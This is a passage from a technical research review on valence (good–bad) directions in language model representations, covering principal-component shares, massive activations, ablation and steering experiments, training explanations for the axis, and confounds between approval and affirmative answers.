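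*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found a less stable valence axis in two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using stories that the two models had written. At the best layer, the first component's correlation with valence reached 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, though picking the best of 30 or 40 layers inflates these figures somewhat. In Apertus, the correlation was near zero through the first half of the network and then rose sharply. In Gemma, on the stories by Apertus, it peaked at layer 16 and fell almost to zero by layer 18.

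Gemma's emotion vectors kept much the same arrangement relative to one another through this collapse, which suggests that valence was still represented there but no longer explained the most variance. The direction of the valence axis also changed between layers, so a direction found at one layer may not be right at another. The choice of stories affected the second component, whose correlation with arousal reached 0.41–0.45 on stories written by Gemma but never exceeded 0.21 on those written by Apertus.

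### How the choice of items sets the share

The effect of item selection is easy to calculate. Suppose valence is one coordinate of each item's vector, and all the other coordinates together have a variance of 25. A researcher picks strongly emotional words, half with valence +3 and half with valence −3. Their valence variance is 9, and its share of the total is

$$\frac{9}{9+25} \approx 26\%$$

Now the researcher adds eight neutral words, with valence 0, for every emotional one. The neutral words vary just as much in everything else, so the other variance is still 25. But the valence variance falls to 9/9 = 1, and its share to

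$$\frac{1}{1+25} \approx 4\%$$

The model and the emotional words are exactly the same in both cases.

Valence's share of the variance also doesn't determine whether it is the first component. If the other 25 units of variance are spread evenly over 100 directions, each has 0.25, and valence comes first even with a 4% share. But if a single unrelated direction has 10 of those 25 units, valence comes second even with a 26% share.

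Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, used far fewer items than Sofroniew and colleagues and found a larger share of the variance. They wrote nine very short stories, one each for anger, disgust, fear, sadness, amusement, inspiration, joy, tenderness and a neutral state, and generated 50 paraphrases of each. They averaged the activations at the last token for each story and computed the principal components of the nine averages. Across 14 models, the first component accounted for 41–58% of the variance.

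Part of the difference from Claude's 26% comes from the number of items. Nine points have at most eight components, so an even split of the variance would give each component 12.5%, compared with 0.6% for 171 points.

The first component can account for much of the variance without representing valence. Radwan and colleagues gave models written descriptions of 28 video clips and compared the descriptions' positions along the first component with people's valence ratings of the clips. The correlations were at least 0.93 in all six Qwen3 models, but 0.28 in Pythia-1.4B, 0.13 in TinyLlama and 0.03 in BLOOM-560M. The first component also accounted for at least 41% of the variance in those three small, older models.

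The same recipe worked for 20 other concepts, such as urgency, sarcasm and concreteness, when the researchers wrote stories that varied in them. They scored each axis by its AUC, the probability that a random example from one end scores above a random example from the other (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On new stories, 17 of the 20 axes scored at least 0.95. Which direction carries the most variance therefore depends largely on what the stories vary in.

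The valence axis did, however, transfer to other text better than the arousal axis. It reached an AUC of 0.832 on a standard set of film reviews without using any labelled reviews, while an arousal axis built in the same way was close to useless on human-rated texts and words. This transfer is better evidence than the 41–58% figure that valence is a prominent feature of these models.

Subtracting one item's embedding from another's can also make the first principal component track valence more closely. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023) used pairs of everyday scenarios that people had ranked by pleasantness. In one pair, the bristles of a new toothbrush either feel soft or hurt the gums. The first principal component of individual scenarios identified the more pleasant one in at most 68.4% of pairs. Computing the component on differences within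 pairs raised the best result to 73.7%, close to the 74.6% of an older model, BERT-large, fine-tuned on the labelled examples.

Freire and colleagues say accuracy improved because comparing two scenarios is easier than judging one alone. Subtracting one scenario's embedding from the other's probably helped too, because both scenarios mention a new toothbrush and the subtraction leaves mostly the difference in pleasantness. Both percentages are the best results among 14 models and several prompt formats, so they are somewhat optimistic. Accuracy kept improving with more components, up to somewhere between 10 and 50, so the first component did not contain all the information about pleasantness in the embeddings.

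### Leading components that have nothing to do with valence

In ordinary text not selected for emotion, the first principal component is usually something other than valence. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran ten models on Wikipedia articles and computed the principal components at a middle layer. The first component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. The cause is massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often including the first token of a text. Early layers write these values largely regardless of what the text says, and later layers direct attention to those tokens by default.

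A few extreme values in one dimension can account for most of the total variance. Suppose one token in 100 has a value of 1,000 in some dimension and the other tokens have 0. The variance in that dimension is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 1{,}000^2 = 9{,}900$. If all the other dimensions together have a variance of 100, this one has 99% of the total.

Any direction perpendicular to the first component can account for at most the variance that component leaves unexplained.

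| Model | First component's share | Most that any perpendicular direction could have |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 21.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 30.0% |

A valence direction tilted towards the first component would have a larger share of the variance than this, but the extra variance would be unrelated to valence. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B because that model's massive activations also occur at other tokens.

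A feature can take up a tiny share of the raw variance and still matter a great deal for the output, so none of this shows that valence is unimportant to these models. Delisle and Tan make the same point about content in general. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a small number of learned directions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders accounted for 99.96% of the variance but missed a third of the variance outside the first component.

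Researchers measuring valence ran into such components early. In *VAST*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) gave OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 the sentence "This is ___" with each of 399 words in the blank. They scored each word by the cosine similarity of its activation to those of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. In the top layer, the scores correlated at only 0.32 with human ratings of pleasantness. Eight of the 768 numbers made up more than 80% of each activation vector's length in that layer, so cosine similarity mostly reflected those eight.

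When Wolfe and Caliskan removed the eight leading principal components from GPT-2's top layer, the correlation rose to 0.76, so valence in that layer becomes easy to see only after the largest components are gone. Those eight components alone predicted the next word's part of speech slightly better than everything that remained, as one would expect in a network that predicts the next word.

The leading component can also reflect the form of an answer. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case study in which removing the leading component at certain layers made the model drop its usual response format and answer directly. The second and third components related more to drawing a conclusion from the reasoning. One case study cannot show how general this is, but it is another example in which the direction of greatest variance was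 not valence.

### What happens when the axis is removed

If a model kept all its information about sentiment on a single valence axis, removing that axis should destroy the information. The two main tests seem to give conflicting results. In an early study, Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction, and the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy on film reviews. But when Radwan and colleagues removed their valence axis from Qwen3-4B, the AUC for classifying film reviews fell only from 0.909 to 0.907.

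Tigges and colleagues took reviews that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly and had the model classify them again with the good–bad direction removed at every token and every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, a loss of 38 of the 50 points that separate a perfect score from guessing. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. The rest of the model was left unchanged, so it could not adapt to the loss.

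Radwan and colleagues removed their axis at a single layer and then trained a new classifier on what was left. The new classifier found sentiment in other directions, so its performance fell only slightly. The drop was still much larger than removing random directions caused, so the axis did carry some sentiment information of its own. Both results can be true, because a model can rely heavily on one direction when it answers even if most of the same information is available elsewhere.

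Tigges and colleagues also used a direction trained specifically to change the model's output, whereas Radwan and colleagues used a first principal component. In another experiment, Tigges and colleagues took pairs of reviews with opposite verdicts and swapped only the values along a single direction. Swapping along the trained direction reversed Pythia-1.4B's verdict in 53.5% of cases, compared with 12.3% for the first principal component of the positive and negative adjectives. Even in a set chosen to vary in sentiment, the direction of greatest variance was a poor guide to the direction that most affected the output.

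Tigges and colleagues also found that, in ordinary web text, clearly positive and negative words sat at the two ends of the sentiment direction, with a large neutral group between them. Most tokens are like the neutral words in the worked example, and they lower the direction's share of the variance. But tokens with no tone of their own can still carry sentiment from the words around them. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half the drop from removing it at every token, because the model had stored the sentiment of the preceding words at the commas.

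"Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models" leaves open whether the direction it reports is a universal sentiment direction or "merely the first principal component" of several directions that different sentiment tasks use. It suggests that the direction could be split into more specific ones.

### What "dominates" can mean

Anyone claiming that valence dominates a set of vectors should specify the set, the share of its variance that the first principal component explains, and the correlation between the vectors' positions along that component and human valence ratings. For Claude's emotion vectors, the set is 171 cleaned averages, the first component explains 26% of the variance, and the correlation is 0.81, measured on 45 of the vectors. The description of the set has to include the layer and whatever the researchers averaged or removed beforehand, since each of these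 can change both numbers.

The evidence supports the claim that "valence dominates $X$" only in the sense that the largest single axis of variation in $X$ closely follows valence. Valence may still account for less than half of the variance in $X$. This pattern often holds when $X$ consists of words or stories that a researcher chose because they differ in evaluation or emotion, though not in every model or at every layer. It does not hold for a model's activations on ordinary text, where the largest axis usually reflects massive activations. The variance along an axis also doesn't show how much the model's output depends on it.

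## Why training would produce a strong good–bad axis

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in text that nobody has labelled as good or bad. A good–bad axis could still arise in several ways. Tracking tone may help the model predict the next token. The different kinds of goodness may be so closely correlated that the model does best to store them together. People call deeds, meals and sentences "good", which may lead the model to represent all three along one direction. Or the axis may come from post-training, the later stage when developers reward some outputs and penalise others. All of these could be true at once, so the most useful evidence would be evidence that fits only one of them.

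### Tone as an aid to prediction

Tone persists through a text. A reviewer who calls the starter delicious will probably praise the dessert too, so a model that keeps track of tone can predict later words better.

Suppose a restaurant review is equally likely to be warm or cold, and has 20 places where the next word is either praise or blame. Warm reviews have praise in 80% of these places and cold reviews in 20%. A model that ignores tone has to give each option 50%, which costs 1 bit per place (the information in one coin toss). A model that knows the tone needs only

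$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

Over 20 places, this saves about 5.6 bits. The model has to work out the tone from the review itself, which reduces the saving by at most 1 bit, so storing one number and reusing it still saves at least 4.5 bits.

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) measured how tone shifts next-word probabilities in three small chat models. The prompts came in sets, such as an acceptance from a PhD programme, a rejection, and a neutral email about the programme. Good news made words like "congratulations" more likely relative to words like "okay" and "noted", and bad news made them less likely, in 79–95% of prompts, depending on the model. Even in the model with the weakest response to good news, the relative odds rose about 14-fold on average. These are chat models, so part of the effect may be learned politeness. Tigges and colleagues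 found that a base model stores sentiment at commas. This is better evidence for the predictive explanation, because a comma has no tone of its own and the stored sentiment is useful only for what comes later.

A model would represent tone because tone helps it predict the next word. But topic and tense help too, so this doesn't explain why tone should account for more variance than they do.

### Compression of correlated features

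Suppose each item has three features: how pleasant it is, how warmly people write about it, and how morally right it is. Each has a variance of 1, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. The first principal component is the sum of the three features divided by √3, and its variance is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The other two principal components have a variance of 0.5 each.

If a model can store only one number per item, the best choice is the sum of the three features, which keeps two-thirds of the variance. Storing pleasantness alone and estimating the other two features from it would recover only 1 + 0.5² + 0.5² = 1.5 of the 3 units of variance, or half. But the sum discards the differences between the features, so it doesn't record that a cheerful fraud is pleasant but wrong.

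Word2vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, compresses text in roughly this way. As Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain, it starts in effect from a table of how often words occur near each other compared with chance:

$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. The word vectors keep only the leading eigenvectors of this table, and each eigenvalue sets the variance along its direction. A distinction that affects many pairs of words therefore gets a high-variance direction, while the weakest distinctions are lost.

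*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) shows that if a two-valued attribute governs which words occur together, it appears as an eigenvector of the word co-occurrence matrix. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) finds that a linear probe can also recover a continuous attribute. Valence, meaning how good or bad a word's connotations are, could be such an attribute if "delicious" appears near "lovely" more often than near "rancid". A linear good–bad direction would then follow from co-occurrence counts alone.

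Nava and Wyart tested the theory on biological and other taxonomies. The leading components separated animals from plants before birds from fish, in both word2vec and the output vectors of Gemma 2B. They did not test valence, which cuts across such categories, so applying the result to good and bad is an extrapolation.

### Why networks learn strong components first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a deep linear network, which only multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to output the item's properties, such as flying. The correlations between items and properties split into components, each with a strength $s$. In their setting, where the inputs are uncorrelated, $s$ is the square root of the component's variance. They worked out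 when the network learns each component.

Let $a$ be the strength that the network has learned so far for one component. It follows

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

where $\tau$ sets the pace of training. Learning starts slowly because the correction to each weight matrix is proportional to the size of the other, and both start near zero. While $a$ is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of $2s/\tau$, so a component that is twice as strong grows twice as fast. From a small starting value $\epsilon$, learning takes about

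$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

In the example with three features, the shared component has a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ and the other two have $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the network has learned 93% of the shared component by $t = 3.5\tau$, but only 17% of each of the others. For a while, it separates good items from bad ones but not pleasant ones from right ones. This order depends on depth, since a network with a single weight matrix learns all the components at about the same time.

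The component learned first doesn't necessarily stay dominant, because every component reaches its full strength with enough training. In the trained network's hidden layer, the variance along a component is proportional to $s$ rather than $s^2$, so the shared component ends up with half of the variance, compared with two-thirds in the data.

The theory only partly applies to transformers. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, applied it to a table of which words can follow which contexts. They trained a two-layer transformer on sentences about organisms, and it separated animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data. It learned finer distinctions, such as which plants reproduce with pollen, between the 40th and the 200th. Their proof assumes squared error, but language models train on cross-entropy. The proof also lets each context's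 vector take any value, while a transformer has to compute that vector from the text. Zhao and Thrampoulidis leave open how transformers fit into the theory.

Even if the order carries over, good–bad may not be the strongest component. When Zhao and Thrampoulidis analysed samples of children's stories and Wikipedia text, the leading components made no sense individually, and combinations of five to seven of them mostly picked out grammatical classes, such as past-tense verbs and prepositions. The small samples probably favoured grammar. Saphra and Lopez also found that an older type of language model learned parts of speech before topics (*Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, 2018). The theory therefore gives a reason to expect a strong good–bad axis among things that differ in evaluation, but not to expect a language model to learn good and bad first.

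If lack of space produces the axis, larger models should give it a smaller share of the variance. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, extended the earlier replication to Gemma 2 models of three sizes. In the base models, the first component's share of the variance among emotion vectors fell from 31.6% at 2 billion parameters to 29.8% at 9 billion and 26.7% at 27 billion. Hollowell had predicted a rise. The component's correlation with human valence ratings hardly changed.

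This is only weak support for compression. Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one but trained the largest from scratch, so size is confounded with training method. The small models' activations also predicted which of 171 emotions a new story depicted about as well as the large models' did. If the small models had lacked the capacity for finer distinctions, their predictions should have been worse.

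### The antonym problem

"Good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts, which is the main difficulty for any explanation based on word counts. Embedding methods place words with similar contexts close together, and most sentences containing one of these words still read naturally with the other. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) identifies this interchangeability as the reason such methods struggle to tell antonyms from synonyms.

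*sense2vec* (2015) has an example from film reviews, with separate vectors for adjectives in positive and negative reviews. In the negative reviews, "bad" had a cosine similarity of 0.863 with "good", between its similarities with "awful" (0.870) and "stupid" (0.845). It seems odd that words with such similar vectors could mark opposite ends of a strong axis.

Many researchers responded by repairing the vectors. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a review of the field, describes methods that add a sentiment objective during training and others that adjust the vectors afterwards. Counter-fitting, a method of the second kind, pushes antonyms apart and pulls synonyms together. It relies on word lists compiled in advance, as *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out. These repairs improve embeddings, but they can't explain a good–bad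 axis in a model that learned from text without them.

Other work suggests that ordinary embeddings already separate the opposites. *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) showed that these embeddings contain enough information to distinguish antonyms from synonyms. According to *Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (2021), antonyms belong to a common category, and their vectors point in opposite directions relative to that category.

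A small example shows how both can be true. Let "good" be (1, 0.27) and "bad" be (1, −0.27), where the first number is whatever the two words share. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{1 - 0.27^2}{1 + 0.27^2} \approx 0.86$$

which is about the value in the film reviews. Subtracting the shared part, (1, 0), leaves (0, 0.27) and (0, −0.27), whose cosine similarity is −1. Two words can therefore be very similar overall and exact opposites along a smaller direction.

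Hollowell's results for token embeddings fit this explanation. In the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, the first component of the emotion vectors built from raw embeddings was almost uncorrelated with human valence ratings (0.03 to 0.07). After Hollowell removed three leading components of emotionally neutral text, the correlation rose to about 0.5. In the largest models, the correlation was already 0.38 before the removal.

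The contexts of "good" and "bad" also differ more over longer stretches of text. Both words can follow "the soup was", but a complaint to the waiter is more likely after "bad". A language model that reads whole pages can learn from more of these differences than word2vec, which uses only nearby words. So the antonym problem is a good reason to expect valence to be small compared with what the two words share, but it doesn't rule out a good–bad axis.

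### One word for many kinds of goodness

A model has one input embedding and one output vector for the token "good", whether the text is about a deed, a meal or a sentence. The probability of "good" as the next word depends on the inner product of the final activation with that output vector, so training pushes the activations just before "good" in the same direction in "the soup was good" and "her decision was good". The same happens with each of the words "bad", "wonderful" and "terrible".

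The model could still keep separate good–bad directions for soups and decisions in its earlier layers. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied when such directions become parallel. Their example is shape, which a network might represent differently for red and blue objects. They measure the cosine similarity $\alpha$ between the two shape directions. In a linear network, its value at the end of training is

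$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

Here $\nu_x$ compares the part of the inputs' shape difference that reverses with colour to the part that stays the same, and $\nu_y$ makes the same comparison for the outputs the network has to produce.

We can apply the same formula to goodness, with deeds and meals in place of red and blue. Suppose the inputs describing good deeds and good meals have nothing in common, so that $\nu_x = 1$. If the words of praise that follow are nearly the same, with $\nu_y = 0.04$, the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.67. If the words are exactly the same, the similarity is 1. A shared vocabulary of praise could therefore give different kinds of goodness similar directions even when the situations have no resemblance. However, Yang and colleagues did not study evaluative words, and their exact solution covers only linear networks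 with two binary concepts.

A good–bad axis in systems that never process words would show that such an axis can form without a shared word. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports valence axes in models of images, audio and human brain recordings. Positions along the image axis correlated at 0.64 with people's valence ratings of 11,811 images. However, the image model, CLIP, learned from captions, so words may have shaped its axis. This is less of a concern for the brain recordings. But the method fits a separate axis for each type of data, using examples grouped by emotion, so the results show that valence can be recovered, not that it would stand out in ordinary data.

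### Valence directions across languages

Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, compared valence directions in English, Polish and French. They used fixed word embeddings that earlier researchers had rotated into a common space, and in each language they found the direction that best predicted people's ratings of words. These are the 95% intervals for the cosine similarity between languages:

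| Languages | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| English and Polish | 0.87–0.89 | 0.79–0.82 |
| English and French | 0.69–0.80 | 0.64–0.73 |
| Polish and French | 0.64–0.75 | 0.65–0.74 |

The high similarities can be partly explained without a universal good–bad axis. The rotation was meant to bring translations close together, which also brings the directions closer. Arousal is also as similar as valence between Polish and French, so the agreement is not specific to valence. The French figures may be lower partly because of noise, since the French direction was based on only about 1,000 rated words, compared with more than 13,000 for English.

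The comparison also can't rule out the shared word as a cause. Von Wright noted that the words for "good" in French, Russian and Greek cover much the same range as the English word. If Polish *dobry* does too, texts in each language would associate the kinds of goodness with one another in the same way.

### Post-training

Post-training is not needed to create a good–bad axis, though it could easily produce one because it rewards or penalises very different outputs on a single scale. Sikora and colleagues' word embeddings had no post-training and still contained valence directions. The valence axis in Hollowell's first base model also appeared in the two smaller ones, and instruction tuning raised its correlation with human ratings only slightly, from 0.71–0.72 to 0.76–0.78.

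Preference training may change how a model uses the axis. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) found that this training strengthened the link between valence and a model's choices, apparently by drawing on a valence representation the model already had.

Hollowell's evidence is weaker here because the stories came from Claude, a post-trained model. When Hollowell split the stories by topic, simple word counts matched emotions across the two halves about as well as the models' vectors did. The arrangement of the emotions may therefore partly reflect Claude's choice of words. This doesn't affect the evidence from word embeddings, which relied on human ratings of words.

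### When and where positive and negative valence form

If a model first learned a general good–bad axis and only later divided it into emotions, we might expect the negative emotions to become steerable together. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) tested steering at successive points in pretraining and found that anger and fear became steerable early, while disgust and sadness became steerable later and more weakly. This is not strong evidence against a general axis, because a model may represent an emotion well before adding that emotion's direction reliably affects the output.

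Positive and negative valence also seem to affect processing at different layers. Venkatesh used activation patching, which runs a model on a neutral prompt but replaces the activations at one layer with those from an emotional prompt. Venkatesh treats the layer where this changes the output most as the one where the emotional content matters most. That layer was typically 14–27% of the way through the network for bad news and 53–66% for good news. Venkatesh concludes that positive and negative valence are distinct processes rather than two ends of one axis.

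That conclusion is uncertain. The paper defines the peak as the layer where patching changes the score most, but doesn't specify whether that means the largest signed change or the largest absolute change. Bad news should lower the score, so if the change is signed, the supposed peak could be a layer where patching had almost no effect. Venkatesh suggests that an early peak may have a simpler explanation, since words like "rejected" and "failed" are easy to recognise without much context. The good-news direction could also steer responses both ways, as one would expect from a common axis. Adding it made responses to neutral prompts more positive in 92–100% of cases, and subtracting it made them more negative in 70–84%.

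Hollowell found a different order with another method. For each emotion vector, Hollowell checked how highly the emotion's own word ranked among the 256,000 tokens the model can output. After the first layer of the four smaller models, the median rank was 1,000 to 1,900 for positive words and 6,700 to 11,300 for negative ones. By the last layer, negative words ranked slightly higher in all six models. Differences in word frequency did not explain why positive words ranked higher after the first layer in the smaller models.

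So negative valence comes first by one measure and positive valence by the other. The measures don't strictly contradict each other, because a word can be read from a vector at a layer where that vector has little effect on the output. Both suggest that positive and negative valence are not exact mirror images, but neither shows which one a model processes first.

### Which causes remain tied

The axis exists without post-training, so the evidence can separate post-training from the other causes. Prediction, compression and the shared word are much harder to separate because ordinary text contains all three patterns at once. They also depend on one another, since correlations between kinds of goodness help prediction only if they affect which words come next, and using one word for many kinds of goodness strengthens those correlations.

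Researchers could separate these explanations by training small models on altered text. To test the shared word, they could replace "good" and other general words of praise with different, unrelated words for deeds, meals and sentences. If the models still learned parallel good–bad directions for deeds and meals, a shared vocabulary would not be necessary. To test compression, they could keep the vocabulary but add enough examples of pleasant wrongdoing and unpleasant duties to remove the correlation between pleasantness and rightness. To test prediction, they could shuffle sentences between documents so that tone no longer persists, though this would also disrupt topic. None of the studies discussed here altered the training text in this way.

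## Approval and truth on one axis when a model answers

The directions in the previous sections mostly came from words, stories and reviews that a model only had to read. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, studied models that are about to give a verdict. They argue that one direction, which they call the valence–assent axis, then represents both what a model judges good and what it accepts as true. They have strong evidence that different kinds of judgement share something, but what is shared is less clear, because in most of their tasks the answer for "good" or "true" is also the affirmative answer.

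### How the axis was found

Lu and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model with 48 layers. They gave it statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." In one prompt, they told the model to answer A if it supported the statement and B if it opposed it. In another, they asked it for a rating from 0 (complete opposition) to 9 (complete support). They selected 134 of 175 statements, on 30 topics, so that the model supported about as many as it opposed. They then computed the principal components of each layer's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer.

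At layer 28, the first component accounted for 26.3% of the variance and correlated at 0.892 with how strongly the model leaned towards support. No other component had a correlation above 0.3. This layer was chosen because the components from the two prompts were most alike there (similarity 0.761).

As with the emotion vectors, this share depends on the choice of items. A two-way split contributes variance in proportion to $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of statements that the model supports. This factor is 1 for an even split and 0.36 if the model supports 90% of the statements. If the whole component came from this split, its share of the variance would fall from 26.3% to about 11% in a 90–10 set.

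### From opinions to words, letters and headlines

Lu and colleagues built two more axes in the same way. For the first, the model classified single words as "Positive" or "Negative". For the second, it judged 100 statements about alphabetical order, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", as "right" or "wrong". They projected the activations from each task onto both the opinion axis and the task's own axis. The two sets of projections correlated at 0.964 for the words and 0.995 for the alphabet statements. For simple sums such as "1 + 2 = 4", the correlation was 0.988.

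Steering along the opinion axis also changed answers in other tasks. Pushing towards "support" made the model rate news headlines as more positive, and pushing the other way made its ratings more negative. In another task, the model chose between two words after a row of Xs. Steering shifted the choice for 80 pairs such as "kind" and "cruel", with a slope of 0.795. For 20 neutral pairs, such as "banana" and "apple", the slope was 0.03, not distinguishable from zero.

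Lu and colleagues found the effects on opinions and headlines in all eight models they tested, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. All eight were instruction-tuned, so the study cannot show whether base models have the same axis.

### Effects on written reasoning

Lu and colleagues also asked models to write out their reasoning before answering. When steered towards the wrong answer, the models got more questions wrong and often invented false premises to support that answer. For example, a model might accept that "ice" comes before "house" because "i" supposedly comes before "h". When asked whether toads are frogs, a model steered towards "no" wrote about the differences between them, while one steered towards "yes" wrote about their classification.

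They conclude that the axis determines the verdict and the model then produces reasons for it. That is possible, but their formula adds the steering vector at every token, so it could also distort each step of the reasoning directly. One of their transcripts fits neither explanation well. Under strong steering towards "right", the 14-billion-parameter model correctly wrote that "house" comes before "ice", then answered "right" to the claim that "ice" comes first. Steering only the reasoning, or only the final answer, would help distinguish the two explanations.

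The models also wrote open-ended evaluations of 30 contested statements. The main model's arguments were still sound 66.7% of the time under the strongest push towards opposing the statements, compared with 36.7% under the strongest push towards supporting them. Eight of the statements were conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, including a flat Earth, so sound arguments against the statements were unsurprisingly easier to produce.

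### Correlated projections and aligned directions

Two axes can point in quite different directions even when projections onto them have a correlation of 0.995. When Lu and colleagues compared the axes directly, the opinion axis had a similarity of only 0.556 with the word axis and 0.640 with the letter axis. If these are cosines, the angles are about 56 and 50 degrees.

A simple example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the activations for true statements centre on +10 along some line and those for false statements on −10, with random noise of variance 1 in every direction. Now take two directions that are at right angles to each other but each have a cosine of 0.4 with that line. The group means project to $0.4 \times (\pm 10) = \pm 4$ on both. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the difference between the groups adds 16 to the variance of each projection and 16 to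 their covariance. The noise adds 1 to each variance but nothing to the covariance, because the directions are perpendicular. The correlation is therefore

$$\frac{16}{16+1} \approx 0.94$$

Two unrelated directions can produce almost perfectly correlated projections if both separate the same two groups. Computing the correlation separately for true and false statements would reveal this. In the example, both correlations are 0.

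The axes overlap more than random directions, which would have a cosine near 0. Cosine similarity with the word axis ranges from 0.327 in Mistral-7B to 0.684 in Qwen2.5-7B, while the projection correlations are all above 0.86.

The steering results are also consistent with axes that only partly align. The opinion and word axes have a cosine of 0.556, so moving an activation one unit along the opinion axis also moves it 0.556 units along the word axis, which could easily be enough to change an answer. The experiments therefore support a shared component that affects several kinds of judgement, but not a single axis that accounts for all of them.

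### The affirmative-answer objection

In the opinion task, one end of the axis means "support", and in the other tasks the corresponding answers are "positive" and "right". All three are affirmative. Lu and colleagues took the activations at the point where the answer forms, when the model was about to answer half of the items affirmatively and half negatively. The first component could therefore represent the upcoming "yes" or "no" rather than anything about value.

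Some of the controls narrow the possible explanations. The opinion task used the letters A and B, while the headline task used M and N, so the axis can't simply stand for the letter A. The affirmative option came first in both letter prompts, but the rating prompts mentioned the negative end first, so option order can't fully explain the results either. The neutral word pairs show that steering doesn't just disturb every choice.

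The choice between "kind" and "cruel" is the best evidence that value matters, because choosing "kind" doesn't affirm any claim. But in 29 of the 80 pairs, the negative word is the positive word with a negating prefix, as in "fair" and "unfair". Other pairs consist of answer words, such as "true" and "false" or "support" and "oppose". Steering towards affirmation could shift the choice in all of these pairs without involving value. A separate slope for pairs like "kind" and "cruel" would be more informative than the pooled one.

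None of the published prompts reverses the link between the affirmative answer and the good or true item. Reversed questions would do this:

| Item | Question | Correct answer | Good or true item? | Affirmative answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All the miners are safe" | Is this headline negative? | no | yes | no |
| "Floods kill twelve" | Is this headline negative? | yes | no | yes |
| "'a' comes before 'b'" | Is this wrong? | no | yes | no |
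| "'b' comes before 'a'" | Is this wrong? | yes | no | yes |

If the axis represents value and truth, the miners and the correct letter order should have high projections. If it represents the affirmative answer, the floods and the incorrect letter order should have high projections instead.

The axis might also mix the headline's value with the model's answer, and asking both versions of each question would show how much each contributes. Suppose a good headline's projection is $v + y$ when the question is "Is this positive?" and $v - y$ when it is "Is this negative?", where $v$ comes from the headline's value and $y$ from the answer. Then $v$ is half the sum of the two projections, and $y$ is half their difference. If the projections were 5 and −1, value would contribute 2 and the answer would contribute 3.

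In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) apply the same arithmetic to models' answers. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages about whether people in short stories had acted wrongly, and asked each question with opposite terms, such as "wrong" and "right". With plain yes/no questions, the models were on average 22 percentage points less likely to express a judgement by answering "yes" to a question that named it than by answering "no" to a question that named its opposite. The models therefore had a preference for "no" that was separate from their judgement of the story.

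Negative questions are a poor substitute for reversed ones. After questions like "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", Huang and colleagues compared the opening "yes" or "no" with the full sentence that followed. If "yes" means "wrong", the two conflicted in 31.3% of replies, compared with 3.3% for plain questions. The judgements in the full sentences still had a correlation of 0.94 with those in unrestricted replies, so the models had mostly kept their judgement and changed what "yes" meant. A better test would use letters that stand for complete propositions, such as "what Finn did was wrong", and try them in both orders.

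Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, concluded that models lean towards "no" in English whether it means agreement or disagreement. The data only partly support this. In the neutral version of the questions, Gemma-2-27B chose the first option, such as "valid", 2,985 times out of 3,394. A consistent model would have answered "no" equally often when asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", but Gemma did so only 1,605 times. When asked whether it agreed, it answered "yes" 2,557 times, so it contradicted itself on at least 952 items, or 28%. A model's "yes" or "no" is therefore an unreliable guide to what it approves of, even if the bias is not always towards "no".

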